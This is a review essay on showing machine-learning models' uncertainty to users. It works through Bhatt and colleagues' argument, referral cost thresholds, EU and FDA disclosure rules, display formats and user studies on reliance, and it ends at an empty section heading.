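Developers who want to make a model transparent usually explain its predictions. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, argue that they should also measure the model's uncertainty and show it to the people concerned. Their example is a tool that estimates the probability of breast cancer. Doctors use it to make a diagnosis, patients to understand theirs, and review boards to check doctors' decisions across many hospitals. The argument has four premises:

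1. Transparency should help people understand, improve and contest a model's predictions.
2. The reasons for a prediction don't show whether the model knows enough to make it.
3. Calibrated uncertainty does show this.
4. People can use uncertainty estimates if developers communicate them well.

If all four are true, a developer who publishes only explanations is leaving out something people need.

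### Do the premises hold?

When a model reports low confidence in a diagnosis, the patient has a reason to ask for a second opinion. A review board could also use confidence scores to choose which decisions to check. A score like "60% sure" is not much help to a patient who wants to contest the diagnosis, because she needs a specific claim to dispute, such as "the model relied on the ragged edge of the growth." Bhatt and colleagues present uncertainty as a complement to explanations, so it doesn't have to serve every purpose.

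The toy network from the first section shows why explaining a prediction isn't enough. At x = 10 it gives a probability of cancer close to 1 because the shadow is so bright. That explanation is accurate, but it doesn't reveal that every training scan had x between −2 and 2. But explanations can expose mistakes that uncertainty estimates miss. If several networks have all learned to rely on a scanner's printed marker, they will agree with one another, while a picture that highlights the marker would alert a radiologist to the mistake.

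The claim about calibration is too strong. The base-rate model is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish one patient from another. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also measuring accuracy, or using a proper scoring rule that covers both. Even a calibrated and accurate model can give patients A and B the same probability of 0.5, and the epistemic estimates that might distinguish them have the faults described earlier. It is more defensible to say that a calibrated probability shows how often predictions like this one are wrong for patients like those in the test. That is enough for many decisions, though it doesn't identify the gaps in what the model has learned.

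The condition "if developers communicate them well" makes the last premise hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on the display. For example, Warren and colleagues found that explaining uncertainty in words made no detectable difference to people's decisions, but a defender could reply that the wording was confusing. Bhatt and colleagues partly guard against this by treating research on communication as a source of hypotheses, which developers should test on real users doing their normal work. A hospital could go further and choose the display and the measure of success in advance, so that a poor result would count against the premise. A system that automatically refers uncertain cases to a radiologist doesn't depend on this premise, since nobody has to interpret the uncertainty estimate.

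### Finding unfairness

Bhatt and colleagues propose three uses for uncertainty, the first of which is making models fairer. They link noisy or indirect measurements to aleatoric uncertainty, and a shortage of training examples from some group to epistemic uncertainty. For example, breast cancer is more common in older patients, so a training set may contain few young patients, and the model may make more errors on them. To find such a gap, developers assemble a validation set that matches the patients the model will serve and look for cases with high epistemic uncertainty. They then identify the groups those cases belong to, perhaps with CLUE, and collect more data from those groups.

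This check can miss errors that all go in the same direction. Random measurement errors spread the data out, so the network learns a larger variance. But if a machine makes every tumour in one group of patients look 3 mm too small, the data have no extra spread, and the network learns the wrong diameters without learning a larger variance. Bhatt and colleagues cite what seems to be an example of this. Obermeyer and others found that an algorithm using medical expenses as a stand-in for illness severely underestimated illness among Black patients. Bhatt and colleagues discuss this as aleatoric uncertainty in the labels, but a model could predict expenses precisely and still be wrong about illness. Developers would need a better measure of illness to find the error.

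A model's form can also cause bias that the check misses. If a model is too simple to represent how cancer looks in young patients, more data won't fix the problem, and all the plausible settings of its weights may make the same mistake. Bhatt and colleagues concede that developers can rarely detect this kind of bias, because it is hard to separate from noise in the data.

Comparing error rates directly is an alternative, but it is difficult when groups are small. Suppose the validation set contains ten young patients and the model gets two of them wrong. Even if its true error rate for young patients were 10%, it would make two or more errors in ten about a quarter of the time.

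Records of who belongs to which group may be wrong too. Suppose two groups are the same size, the records put a random 10% of each in the other group, and the model's error rates differ by 10 percentage points. The measured difference will be 8 points, because each recorded group includes some members of the other. Developers who know how often the records are wrong can correct for this. If nobody recorded group membership and developers have to predict it from another dataset, they generally can't determine the true difference.

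Referring uncertain cases to experts can also help make predictions fairer between groups. When two groups have different cancer rates, an imperfect model generally can't be calibrated for both and also have the same rates of missed cancers and false alarms in both. Bhatt and colleagues cite research showing that referrals can resolve this conflict. However, patients in the group with more uncertain predictions would then wait for a specialist more often, which is itself a disadvantage.

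### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

The second use is making decisions. Decision theory combines the predictive distribution with the cost of each possible mistake:

a* = argminₐ Σ_y L(a | y) p(y | x)

Here L(a | y) is the cost of action a when the true diagnosis is y, and a* is the action with the lowest expected cost. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a missed cancer might cost 100 times as much as a false alarm. They also describe a "reject option", which means handing the case to a human expert. Suppose a missed cancer costs 100, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.5, and correct reports cost nothing. If p is the probability of cancer, the expected costs are:

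- 100p for reporting that the patient is healthy
- 1 − p for reporting cancer
- 0.5 for a referral

Reporting "healthy" has a lower expected loss than a referral when 100p is less than 0.5, which means p is below 0.5%. Reporting cancer has a lower expected loss when 1 − p is less than 0.5, which means p is above 50%. The system refers everyone in between.

| Probability of cancer | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of referral | Cost of "cancer" | Best action |
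|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.998 | Report healthy |
| 3% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.97 | Refer |
| 30% | 30 | 0.5 | 0.70 | Refer |
| 88% | 88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | Report cancer |

A simpler rule, which Bhatt and colleagues use elsewhere, is to refer a patient whenever the more likely answer has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. With these costs, that rule makes the wrong choice in two rows of the table. At a 3% chance of disease, it classifies the patient as healthy because the chance of error is below 5%, although missing the disease would be a very serious error. At 88%, it refers her because the chance of error is 12%, although a false alarm would do little harm.

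The thresholds depend heavily on the costs. If a false alarm cost 10, perhaps because it led directly to surgery, the system would report cancer only above 95%. A fixed referral cost of 0.5 also assumes that the radiologist is always right. If she missed 5% of cancers, a referral would cost 0.5 + 5p, and the range for referrals would shrink to between about 0.53% and 8.3%. Above 8.3%, reporting cancer immediately has a lower expected cost than a referral, because she might miss the cancer.

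The lower threshold also requires good calibration at very small probabilities, which is hard to check. Among 1,000 patients with a stated probability of 0.4%, the hospital should expect four cancers, but chance alone could easily produce anything from one to eight. Eight cancers would be a rate of 0.8%, high enough that the system should have referred the whole group. A low ECE provides little reassurance, because errors of a few tenths of a percentage point hardly affect it.

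The rule uses only the averaged probability of cancer, so it treats patients A and B alike. The difference between them matters after the referral, when a doctor must either order another examination or rely on her own reading. Bhatt and colleagues note that little research has examined how people use the two kinds of uncertainty in their decisions.

### Trust that the model deserves

The third use is helping people form trust in a model. Bhatt and colleagues start from Lee and See's theory that trust in an automated system depends on its ability, its developers' intentions, and how predictable and understandable it is. Uncertainty estimates could affect all three. Very large uncertainty may make the model seem incompetent. Users who learn that the developers hid the uncertainty may doubt their intentions, and uncertainty that appears for no obvious reason makes the model seem unpredictable.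 Bhatt and colleagues call these links speculation and say that researchers had barely explored how uncertainty estimates relate to trust.

A doctor who trusts a bad model more will make more mistakes, so Bhatt and colleagues want trust to match what the model can do, both overall and from case to case. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time and a doctor gives each of its answers 80% trust. Her trust is correct on average, but like the base-rate model's probabilities, it doesn't help her decide which answers to check. Uncertainty estimates could help with that if they separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones.

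Showing uncertainty can also raise trust for a bad reason. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that people without the time or skill to study the numbers may take their presence as a sign that the developers are sincere. If so, a badly calibrated model would gain as much trust from the display as a well-calibrated one.

Showing uncertainty can also make people trust a model too little. In a hypothetical example from Bhatt and colleagues, a model predicts the stage of a patient's breast cancer and shows a 95% interval. For many healthy patients, the interval is wide enough to include early-stage cancer, so the model looks imprecise and doctors start to override it every time, even if its predictions are sound. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the predictive distribution, might have been a better choice.

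A narrower interval makes the same prediction look more precise without reducing its uncertainty. For example, a model might estimate a tumour's diameter at 14 mm, with a standard deviation of 3 mm, when surgeons operate on tumours above 18 mm. The 95% interval, 8 to 20 mm, includes diameters that call for surgery, but the interquartile range, 12 to 16 mm, doesn't. The chance that the tumour is larger than 18 mm is about 9% whichever interval is shown, so showing the doctor that figure would be more useful.

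### A test of uncertainty combined with explanations

An experiment by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, *Why not both?* (2025), tested whether uncertainty and explanations complement each other. The abstract gives the number of participants as 120, but the methods section and the conclusions give it as 112. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. After rating their own confidence, they saw some help from a model and gave a final answer. There were four groups:

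- The first saw only the model's prediction.
- The second also saw the probability the model gave to its prediction.
- The third saw all this and the model's recall for each income class, which is the share of people in that class whom it classifies correctly.
- The fourth saw all this and charts, made with SHAP, of how much each fact mattered.

The model was right in 75% of cases, and the participants did about as well without its help. With its help, the three groups that saw probabilities were significantly more accurate than the model, while the group that saw only predictions was not. The gains came mainly when a participant was unsure and the model was confident.

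The charts didn't noticeably improve accuracy, and when both the participant and the model were confident, accuracy fell in the group that saw the charts. But that group understood the model much better. When asked which fact had mattered most in one person's case, 64% of the group answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other groups. They were also better at predicting the model's answers and choosing changes that would reverse an answer, though no better at spotting the model's errors.

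This is evidence that explanations add something to uncertainty. Bhatt and colleagues mainly claim that uncertainty adds something to explanations, which the study can't test because no group saw explanations without uncertainty. It is also unclear whether probabilities helped more than plain predictions. The group that saw only predictions improved the most over its own unaided answers, though it had more room to improve than the two groups with the most information. The fourth group included only people who had passed a short test on reading the charts, which may have screened out less attentive participants.

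Showing recall may even have done harm. *Why not both?* treats recall as the chance that a prediction of a given class is correct, but that is precision. Suppose half the people are high earners, as in the experiment, and a model recognises 91% of the low earners and 59% of the high earners. Its "low" predictions are right only 69% of the time and its "high" predictions 87% of the time, so the class with the better recall has the less reliable predictions.

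Participants who saw recall seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion. When they were unsure and the model confidently disagreed with them, they switched to "low" in 89% of cases and to "high" in 41%, compared with 60% and 57% for participants who saw only the probability. Across all cases, changed answers were right 58% of the time in the group that saw recall and 67% of the time in the group that saw only the probability. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a second measure of uncertainty can mislead people who misread it.

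### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains Europe's main disclosure rules, which apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the instructions for such a system to state its tested level of accuracy, the metrics behind that figure, and any known circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also describe the system's performance for specific groups of people. Article 15 requires the level of accuracy to be appropriate. Neither article expressly requires an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

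The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what companies should submit when they apply to sell a device that uses AI. The guidance isn't binding, but it recommends that the labelling explain what the model's output means, give confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and report performance for important subgroups, such as patients of different ages or scans from different equipment. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

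The confidence intervals that the FDA draft recommends describe how precisely a test measured the device's average performance. If a network finds 90 of 100 cancers in a test, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 83% to 94%. Finding 900 of 1,000 would narrow the interval to between 88% and 92%, but a doctor still couldn't tell from it whether the network missed a cancer in the scan in front of her.

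The draft also recommends disclosing known limitations, and one of its examples is close to a statement of epistemic uncertainty. If the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that diagnosis.

The agency may later ask for more from devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on them, but the paper imposes no requirements. According to the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, testing could examine whether a device explains its uncertainty.

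## Words, numbers and pictures for showing uncertainty

The format of an uncertainty estimate affects how people read it. Take the earlier tumour estimate of 14 mm, with a standard deviation of 3 mm and a 9% chance that the tumour is above 18 mm, the size at which surgeons operate. A developer could show this prediction in at least seven ways:

| Format | What the doctor sees | What it keeps | What it loses |
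|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "Very likely to be smaller than 18 mm" | A rough idea of the chance | The number, and the chances for other sizes |
| Percentage | "9% chance that it is larger than 18 mm" | The chance for one size | The best estimate, and the chances for other sizes |
| Frequency | "Of 100 patients with this prediction, 9 have a tumour larger than 18 mm" | The same chance, as a count of people | The same as a percentage |
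| Interval | "14 mm, with a 95% interval of 8 to 20 mm" | The best estimate and the range | Which sizes within the range are more likely |
| Density curve | A bell-shaped curve that peaks at 14 mm | The whole distribution | Exact chances, since the reader has to judge areas by eye |
| Quantile dot plot | 20 dots, 2 of them above 18 mm | The shape, and chances to the nearest 5% | Rare outcomes, such as the 2% chance of more than 20 mm |
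| Animated draws | 13 mm, then 17 mm, then 11 mm, and so on | The whole distribution, given enough time | Precision, if the viewer stops early |

### Words

The table uses "very likely" as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guideline defines it, to mean a probability above 90%. According to Bhatt and colleagues, Budescu and others (2012) found that the public took the phrase to mean around 60%. A patient who read it that way would think her tumour had a 40% chance of being larger than 18 mm, more than four times the true figure.

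One person tends to use words like "probably" consistently, but different people mean quite different things by them, so no choice of word will suit everyone. The same problem arises when a chatbot uses these words. The simplest remedy is to give the word and the number together, as in "very likely (91%)".

Categories take less effort to understand than numbers, which helps people who struggle with statistics. Bhatt and colleagues praise GRADE, a system that rates the evidence for medical treatments in four categories from high to very low, because it defines each category in detail. But any cut-off separates cases that are nearly the same. For example, a cut-off at 90% puts patients at 89% and 91% in different categories.

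### Percentages and frequencies

Many people can't compare even simple percentages. In a 2010 survey by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero in Germany and the United States, 20% of participants couldn't say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Almost 30% couldn't do the same with 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The "1 in" form may be harder because a larger number means a smaller risk.

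People also pay too much attention to the numerator of a fraction. They may see 10 in 100 as more than 1 in 10, which is called ratio bias, or think that 9/11 (0.82) is smaller than 10/13 (0.77), which is called denominator neglect. Bhatt and colleagues therefore recommend using the same denominator throughout, preferably a power of ten. An icon array, such as a grid of 100 small figures with nine coloured, makes the denominator visible.

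Frequencies help most when someone has to combine several probabilities. Suppose 1% of patients have cancer, and a network flags 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Few people can work out from these percentages how likely a flagged patient is to have cancer. Counts make this easier. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have cancer, and the network flags 9 of them, along with 99 of the other 990. So 9 of the 108 flagged patients, or about 8%, have cancer. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) cites research by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which more medical experts got this kind of problem right when they saw counts.

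For a single probability, Bhatt and colleagues find no conclusive evidence for either format. They suggest frequencies for audiences that underestimate risk, because people tend to see a risk as higher when it appears as a frequency. This uses one bias to correct another, and it could backfire if the developer misjudges the audience.

Even people who understand percentages tend to treat low probabilities as higher than they are and high ones as lower. Zhang and Maloney found that the distortion follows the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). In a simple version, the perceived log-odds are a fixed fraction of the true ones. If that fraction were 0.6, a 9% chance would feel like 20% and a 95% chance like 85%. Users could therefore misjudge how likely an outcome is even when the network's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

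The way a probability is framed also affects how people respond to it. Patients prefer a treatment with an 80% chance of survival to one with a 20% chance of death, although the two are the same. People are more cautious when they read that a model has a 95% chance of being right than when they read that it has a 5% chance of being wrong. Stating both sides can counter this effect, as in "91 of 100 such tumours are smaller than 18 mm, and 9 are larger."

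### Intervals that cover different things

Error bars on a chart can stand for several quantities. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, cite a review of articles in *Nature Methods* from 2012. The bars showed a standard error in 49% of cases and a standard deviation in 42%, and in 5% the article didn't specify what they showed.

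The most serious confusion is between a confidence interval, which here covers an average, and a prediction interval, which covers an individual case. Suppose the hospital has records of 900 similar patients, whose tumours averaged 14 mm with a standard deviation of 3 mm. The 95% intervals are:

- for the average, 14 ± 1.96 × 3/√900, or 13.8 to 14.2 mm
- for the next patient, 14 ± 1.96 × 3, or about 8 to 20 mm

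More records would narrow only the confidence interval for the average, as with the intervals in the FDA's draft guidance. A doctor who mistook that interval for the range for this patient's tumour would rule out surgery.

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman tested how much the choice between confidence intervals and prediction intervals matters. Participants imagined competing to slide a boulder across ice, with a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars" for the longer slide. They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 57%, so it was worth about 18 Ice Dollars on average. Each participant saw a chart with one type of 95% interval, based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. The confidence intervals were about two metres wide and didn't overlap, whereas the prediction intervals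 were about 60 metres wide and overlapped almost entirely.

Of 2,351 participants, 1,743 passed an attention check. Those who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more for the boulder and overestimated its chance of winning, compared with those who saw prediction intervals. In a second experiment, drawing the confidence intervals on the wider axis reduced the error, but not as much as showing prediction intervals or animated draws did.

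A correctly labelled prediction interval can still mislead. Some readers assume that every value inside it is equally likely. For an interval of 8 to 20 mm, they would put the chance of a tumour above 18 mm at 17% instead of 9%. If the interval is drawn on a bar chart, people also tend to judge values inside the bar as more likely than values above it. A 95% interval may also not be what the user needs, since a surgeon might accept a larger risk of error in one case than in another.

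### Density curves and dot plots

A density curve shows the whole distribution, so there is no need to choose a level. But people often read the height of a histogram or curve as the value of a quantity, when it represents how concentrated the probability is. The curve for this tumour has a height of 0.13 at 14 mm, meaning a probability of about 13% per millimetre near that point. To find the chance of a tumour above 18 mm, the doctor has to compare the area under the curve to the right of 18 mm with the total area.

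A quantile dot plot replaces the area with dots that she can count. To make one with 20 dots, the developer divides the distribution into 20 equally likely slices and places a dot at the middle quantile of each, from 2.5% to 97.5%. Here are the dots for the tumour, grouped by size:

| 8–10 mm | 10–12 mm | 12–14 mm | 14–16 mm | 16–18 mm | 18–20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ●● | ●●● | ●●●●● | ●●●●● | ●●● | ●● |

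Two of the 20 dots lie above 18 mm, which gives a chance of 10%, close to the true 9%. Because the dots are placed at quantiles, the picture is the same every time, whereas random draws could have put no dots or five above 18 mm. The surgeon can also choose her own level of risk. If she accepts a 1-in-20 chance that the tumour is larger than she has planned for, she leaves out the rightmost dot and plans for about 19 mm.

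Kay and colleagues developed these plots for a phone app that predicts when buses will arrive. They tested them on 541 people, 90% of whom already used such an app. Each person saw four displays: a density curve, a plot of 50 stripes, and dot plots with 20 and 100 dots. People answered questions relevant to everyday decisions, such as how likely a bus was to arrive within ten minutes, before someone could buy coffee.

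The average error was small and similar for all four displays, so Kay and colleagues focused on how consistent the estimates were. With 20 dots, estimates of a 50% chance had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points and were about 1.15 times as precise as estimates from the density curve. Estimates from 100 dots were no more precise than those from the curve, probably because people stopped counting and judged the area instead. Participants were also more confident with 20 dots than with 100 (81 versus 73 on a 100-point scale). More confident answers tended to be more accurate only with 20 dots, and that correlation was weak.

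An improvement of 1 to 3 percentage points is modest, and participants found the density curve more attractive. Kay and colleagues recommend either display for a small screen. They also advise placing the best estimate on the distribution, because they found that early designs with the estimate at the edge of the screen made it too easy to read the number and ignore the uncertainty.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, studied people's decisions rather than their estimates. Dot plots made decisions more consistent than those of a control group. Cumulative curves, which show the chance of an arrival before each time, did nearly as well. Both did better than text, whose results depended on the probability interval it gave.

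### Animated draws

A hypothetical outcome plot shows one random draw from the distribution at a time. A doctor sees a tumour of 13 mm, then 17 mm, then 11 mm, and can count how often it is larger than 18 mm. She can read the plot without statistical training, but she has to watch it for a while. At 0.4 seconds per draw, 20 draws take eight seconds, and about 15% of viewers who stopped there would see no tumour above 18 mm.

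*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) compared the animation with two static displays, error bars and violin plots. A violin plot is a density curve mirrored to make a symmetrical shape. The 288 participants, 96 for each display, answered questions about the amounts of fictitious chemicals in vials of seawater. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for questions that compared chemicals.

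| Question | Correct answer | Animated draws | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often is B larger than A? | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| The same, with A and B rising and falling together | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| How often is B the largest of three? | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

For a single chemical, the animation usually did about as well as the static displays. It did worse when people had to estimate the average of a widely spread quantity. Their estimates were off by an average of 9.6 parts per million with the animation, compared with 4.2 with violin plots and 2.1 with error bars, which mark the average with a line.

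Doctors need to compare estimates to know whether a tumour has grown. Suppose the network estimated 12 mm last year and 14 mm this year, each with a standard deviation of 3 mm. If the errors are independent, the chance that the tumour has grown is 68%. But if the network tends to make the same error on the same patient, with a correlation of 0.9, the chance is 93%. The intervals look the same in both cases. An animation that draws both sizes together would distinguish the two cases, if the developers know the correlation.

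The errors with static displays were so large that Hullman and colleagues checked for a mistake in their instructions. Many participants estimated the chance that B was larger than A at below 50%, although B had the higher average. None of the static displays plotted the difference between the chemicals, which also put them at a disadvantage. For the tumour, a dot plot of its growth since last year would answer the doctor's question without animation.

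Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, extended the idea to trends. Their two experiments compared animated bars and lines against error bars and against many lines drawn at once.

Bhatt and colleagues cite *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), by Kale and others, for the finding that the best display for estimating the size of an effect may not be the best for making a decision. For example, if surgery makes sense only above a 50% chance, a surgeon who reads a 9% chance as 20% has made a large error but will still decide correctly, while an error of two points near 50% could change her decision.

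None of these displays separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Kruschke's method is meant to show both by drawing several density curves on one plot, each from a different plausible model. Bhatt and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how well people read such plots.

### Forecasts on a hospital ward

A forecast over time usually appears as a line with a shaded band that widens further into the future. A fan chart uses several shades instead of one. A spaghetti plot draws each model's forecast as a separate line, which can distract readers from the range the lines cover.

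Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested such bands on 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. The software forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent over the next 30 days. Everyone used three versions:

| | Line only | Line and 95% band | Line, band and past accuracy |
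|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Finding days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding days when care demand is least uncertain | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Finding days when absences are most uncertain | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The last three rows are scores that penalise both missed days and wrongly chosen ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Adding the band lowered confidence by about one point, a statistically significant drop. Adding a comparison of past forecasts with what happened seemed to restore about half of this, but that difference could be due to chance. Everyone also saw that version last, after practising with the others.

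Participants often judged uncertainty by the height of the band instead of its width. Suppose the forecast is eight nurses on Tuesday, with a band from seven to nine, and five on Wednesday, with a band from two to eight. Wednesday is far less certain, but someone judging by height would pick Tuesday as the more uncertain day. People made this mistake even after reading an on-screen note explaining that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

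Lower confidence may be appropriate, because a line shown alone can make a forecast look more certain than it is. In this study, though, confusion probably explains at least part of the drop, since many people misread the bands. Rollwagen and colleagues also drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study can't show how much confidence the forecasts deserved. They note that in earlier studies, by contrast, people understood prediction intervals without help and became more confident. Their own study had 16 participants, all from one hospital, so it gives reason to be careful with bands but doesn't settle whether uncertainty displays work in general.

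Even staff who understood the band could be unsure how to use it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend including such advice in the display and replacing the bands with coloured risk categories or warnings, with details available on request. Coloured categories would bring back the problem of cut-offs that users don't know or misread, so they would need clear definitions.

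But advice shouldn't replace the probabilities. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who were told the best action. Kay and colleagues' explanation is that the best policy sometimes means salting roads that don't freeze, and after a few such cases people stop trusting the advice. A ward manager might likewise stop trusting advice to schedule spare nurses after a few shifts when they weren't needed.

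### Testing a format with its users

Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026) write in *CURE2026*, a workshop description, that there is still no consensus on guidelines for communicating uncertainty. This makes it more important to follow Bhatt and colleagues' advice to test displays on real users at work. A doctor with two minutes to decide, a patient trying to understand her diagnosis and an engineer looking for faults in the model may each need a different display. Doctors also differ in how much statistics they know and how open they are to such tools.

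This research should start before anyone designs a display, by finding out which decision users face and what would help them make it. Bhatt and colleagues cite a medical tool that worked well in the laboratory but that clinicians rejected, partly because they saw little need for it.

For the tumour prediction, a hospital could show surgeons past cases, some with an interval and some with a dot plot. It would ask them how likely each tumour was to be larger than 18 mm and whether they would operate, then compare their answers with the sizes measured after surgery or on later scans. If one format led to better estimates and the other to better decisions, the hospital should give surgeons the second. It would need to test separately whether patients understood the prediction.

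## What people do when shown a model's uncertainty

A doctor over-relies on a network that reads scans when she accepts a wrong diagnosis from it, and under-relies on it when she rejects a right one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. Reliance describes what people do, so it differs from trust, which is what they believe or feel about the network. A busy doctor may follow a network she distrusts because she has no time to read the scan herself.

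Joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, is different again. Suppose 100 scans have two possible answers each, and the network is right about 80 of them:

| The doctor | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Sees no uncertainty display | 72 | 12 | 80 |
| Becomes more cautious about every scan | 64 | 8 | 76 |
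| Becomes more cautious only when the network is wrong | 72 | 6 | 86 |

The doctor who becomes more cautious about every scan accepts 40% of the model's wrong diagnoses instead of 60%, so she over-relies less. But she makes four more mistakes than she did without the display. A fall in over-reliance alone therefore doesn't show that a display helped.

Measuring reliance takes some care, because people can reach the same answer as a model on their own. In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *I'm Not Sure, But*, people who never saw a chatbot's yes-or-no answers still matched them 58% of the time, compared with 81% for people who saw them. Other researchers ask for an answer before and after the advice. For quantities, they can then compute the weight of advice, which Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) use in *Balancing the Unknown*:

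weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the doctor measures a tumour at 10 mm, the network estimates 14 mm and she settles on 13 mm, the weight is 3/4. The weight measures how far she moved towards the network's estimate, but not whether her final answer is more accurate.

### From calibrated confidence to better decisions

It is tempting to think that if a network's confidence is calibrated, showing it must improve decisions. But several other things also have to be true:

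1. The confidence separates the network's right answers from its wrong ones.
2. The user understands the number as the developers meant it.
3. She accepts confident answers and checks doubtful ones.
4. When she checks, she does better than the network would have done.

Calibration guarantees none of these, and the base-rate model already fails the first.

The best-known evidence on the last condition is an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020). *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants were more likely to trust recommendations with confidence above 80% and more sceptical of those below 60%. But their decisions did not improve, because people also struggled with the cases that were hard for the model, according to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026).

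Suppose the scan network is confident about 80 scans in 100 and is right on 90% of those but only 55% of the other 20, for an overall accuracy of 83%. Handing the 20 doubtful scans to a doctor raises accuracy to 89% if she is right on 85% of them, leaves it at 83% if she is right on 55%, and lowers it to 80% if she is right on 40%. A hospital can measure her accuracy on these scans before anyone designs a display.

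Seeing a model's confidence can also help people decide when to give up their own answer, as it seemed to in *Why not both?*. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bansal and others (2021) in which numerical confidence improved people's performance at judging the sentiment of texts and answering questions. The 2020 result is therefore best read as a warning about tasks where people and models fail on the same cases, rather than about showing confidence in general.

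### When the confidence marks the errors

Fregosi and colleagues tested how much the quality of an AI's confidence matters. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles (50%), compared with the 26% that people got right alone in a pilot study.

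For eight puzzles, the confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. For seven it was the other way round, and for the remaining five it was medium. The last two rows of the table give the paper's odds as percentages.

| | Confidence matched the advice | Confidence was the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after the advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Started right, saw wrong advice, ended wrong | 12% | 32% |
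| Started wrong, saw right advice, stayed wrong | 35% | 86% |

Confidence clearly affected what people did, and low confidence in correct advice was especially harmful. People also rated advice as more useful when its confidence was high (2.48 out of 4, against 1.87 for low confidence). Whether the confidence matched the advice made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

Fregosi and colleagues compare "calibrated" confidence, which identified every error, with "miscalibrated" confidence, which was exactly backwards. High-confidence advice in their calibrated condition was never wrong, whereas advice given with 90% confidence is wrong one time in ten if it is calibrated in the usual sense. The benefit of ordinary calibrated confidence therefore probably lies somewhere between these two extremes. Everyone also saw the same advice and confidence level for a given puzzle,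 so some of the difference between conditions may come from the puzzles themselves. All the advice came with a confidence level, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

Poelitz and colleagues included a more realistic signal. In their task, a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI picks and places it, but the person can't see the AI's pieces. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether the AI had chosen the intended piece. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong choices, and their judgements were no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50).

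Some participants instead saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt whenever the choice was wrong. They accepted only 36% of the wrong choices but 74% of the right ones. Part of this improvement came from the description. The researchers could match the doubt to the errors only because they already knew which choices were wrong.

In another version, the expressions of doubt followed the model's own uncertainty estimate, which had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for detecting errors. People deferred to these messages too, but their decisions did not improve. This supports the first condition in the list, that a display can't help people find errors that the underlying score doesn't detect. Participants judged recordings and did not work with the AI themselves, so they couldn't ask it which piece it meant.

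### What people take a confidence level to mean

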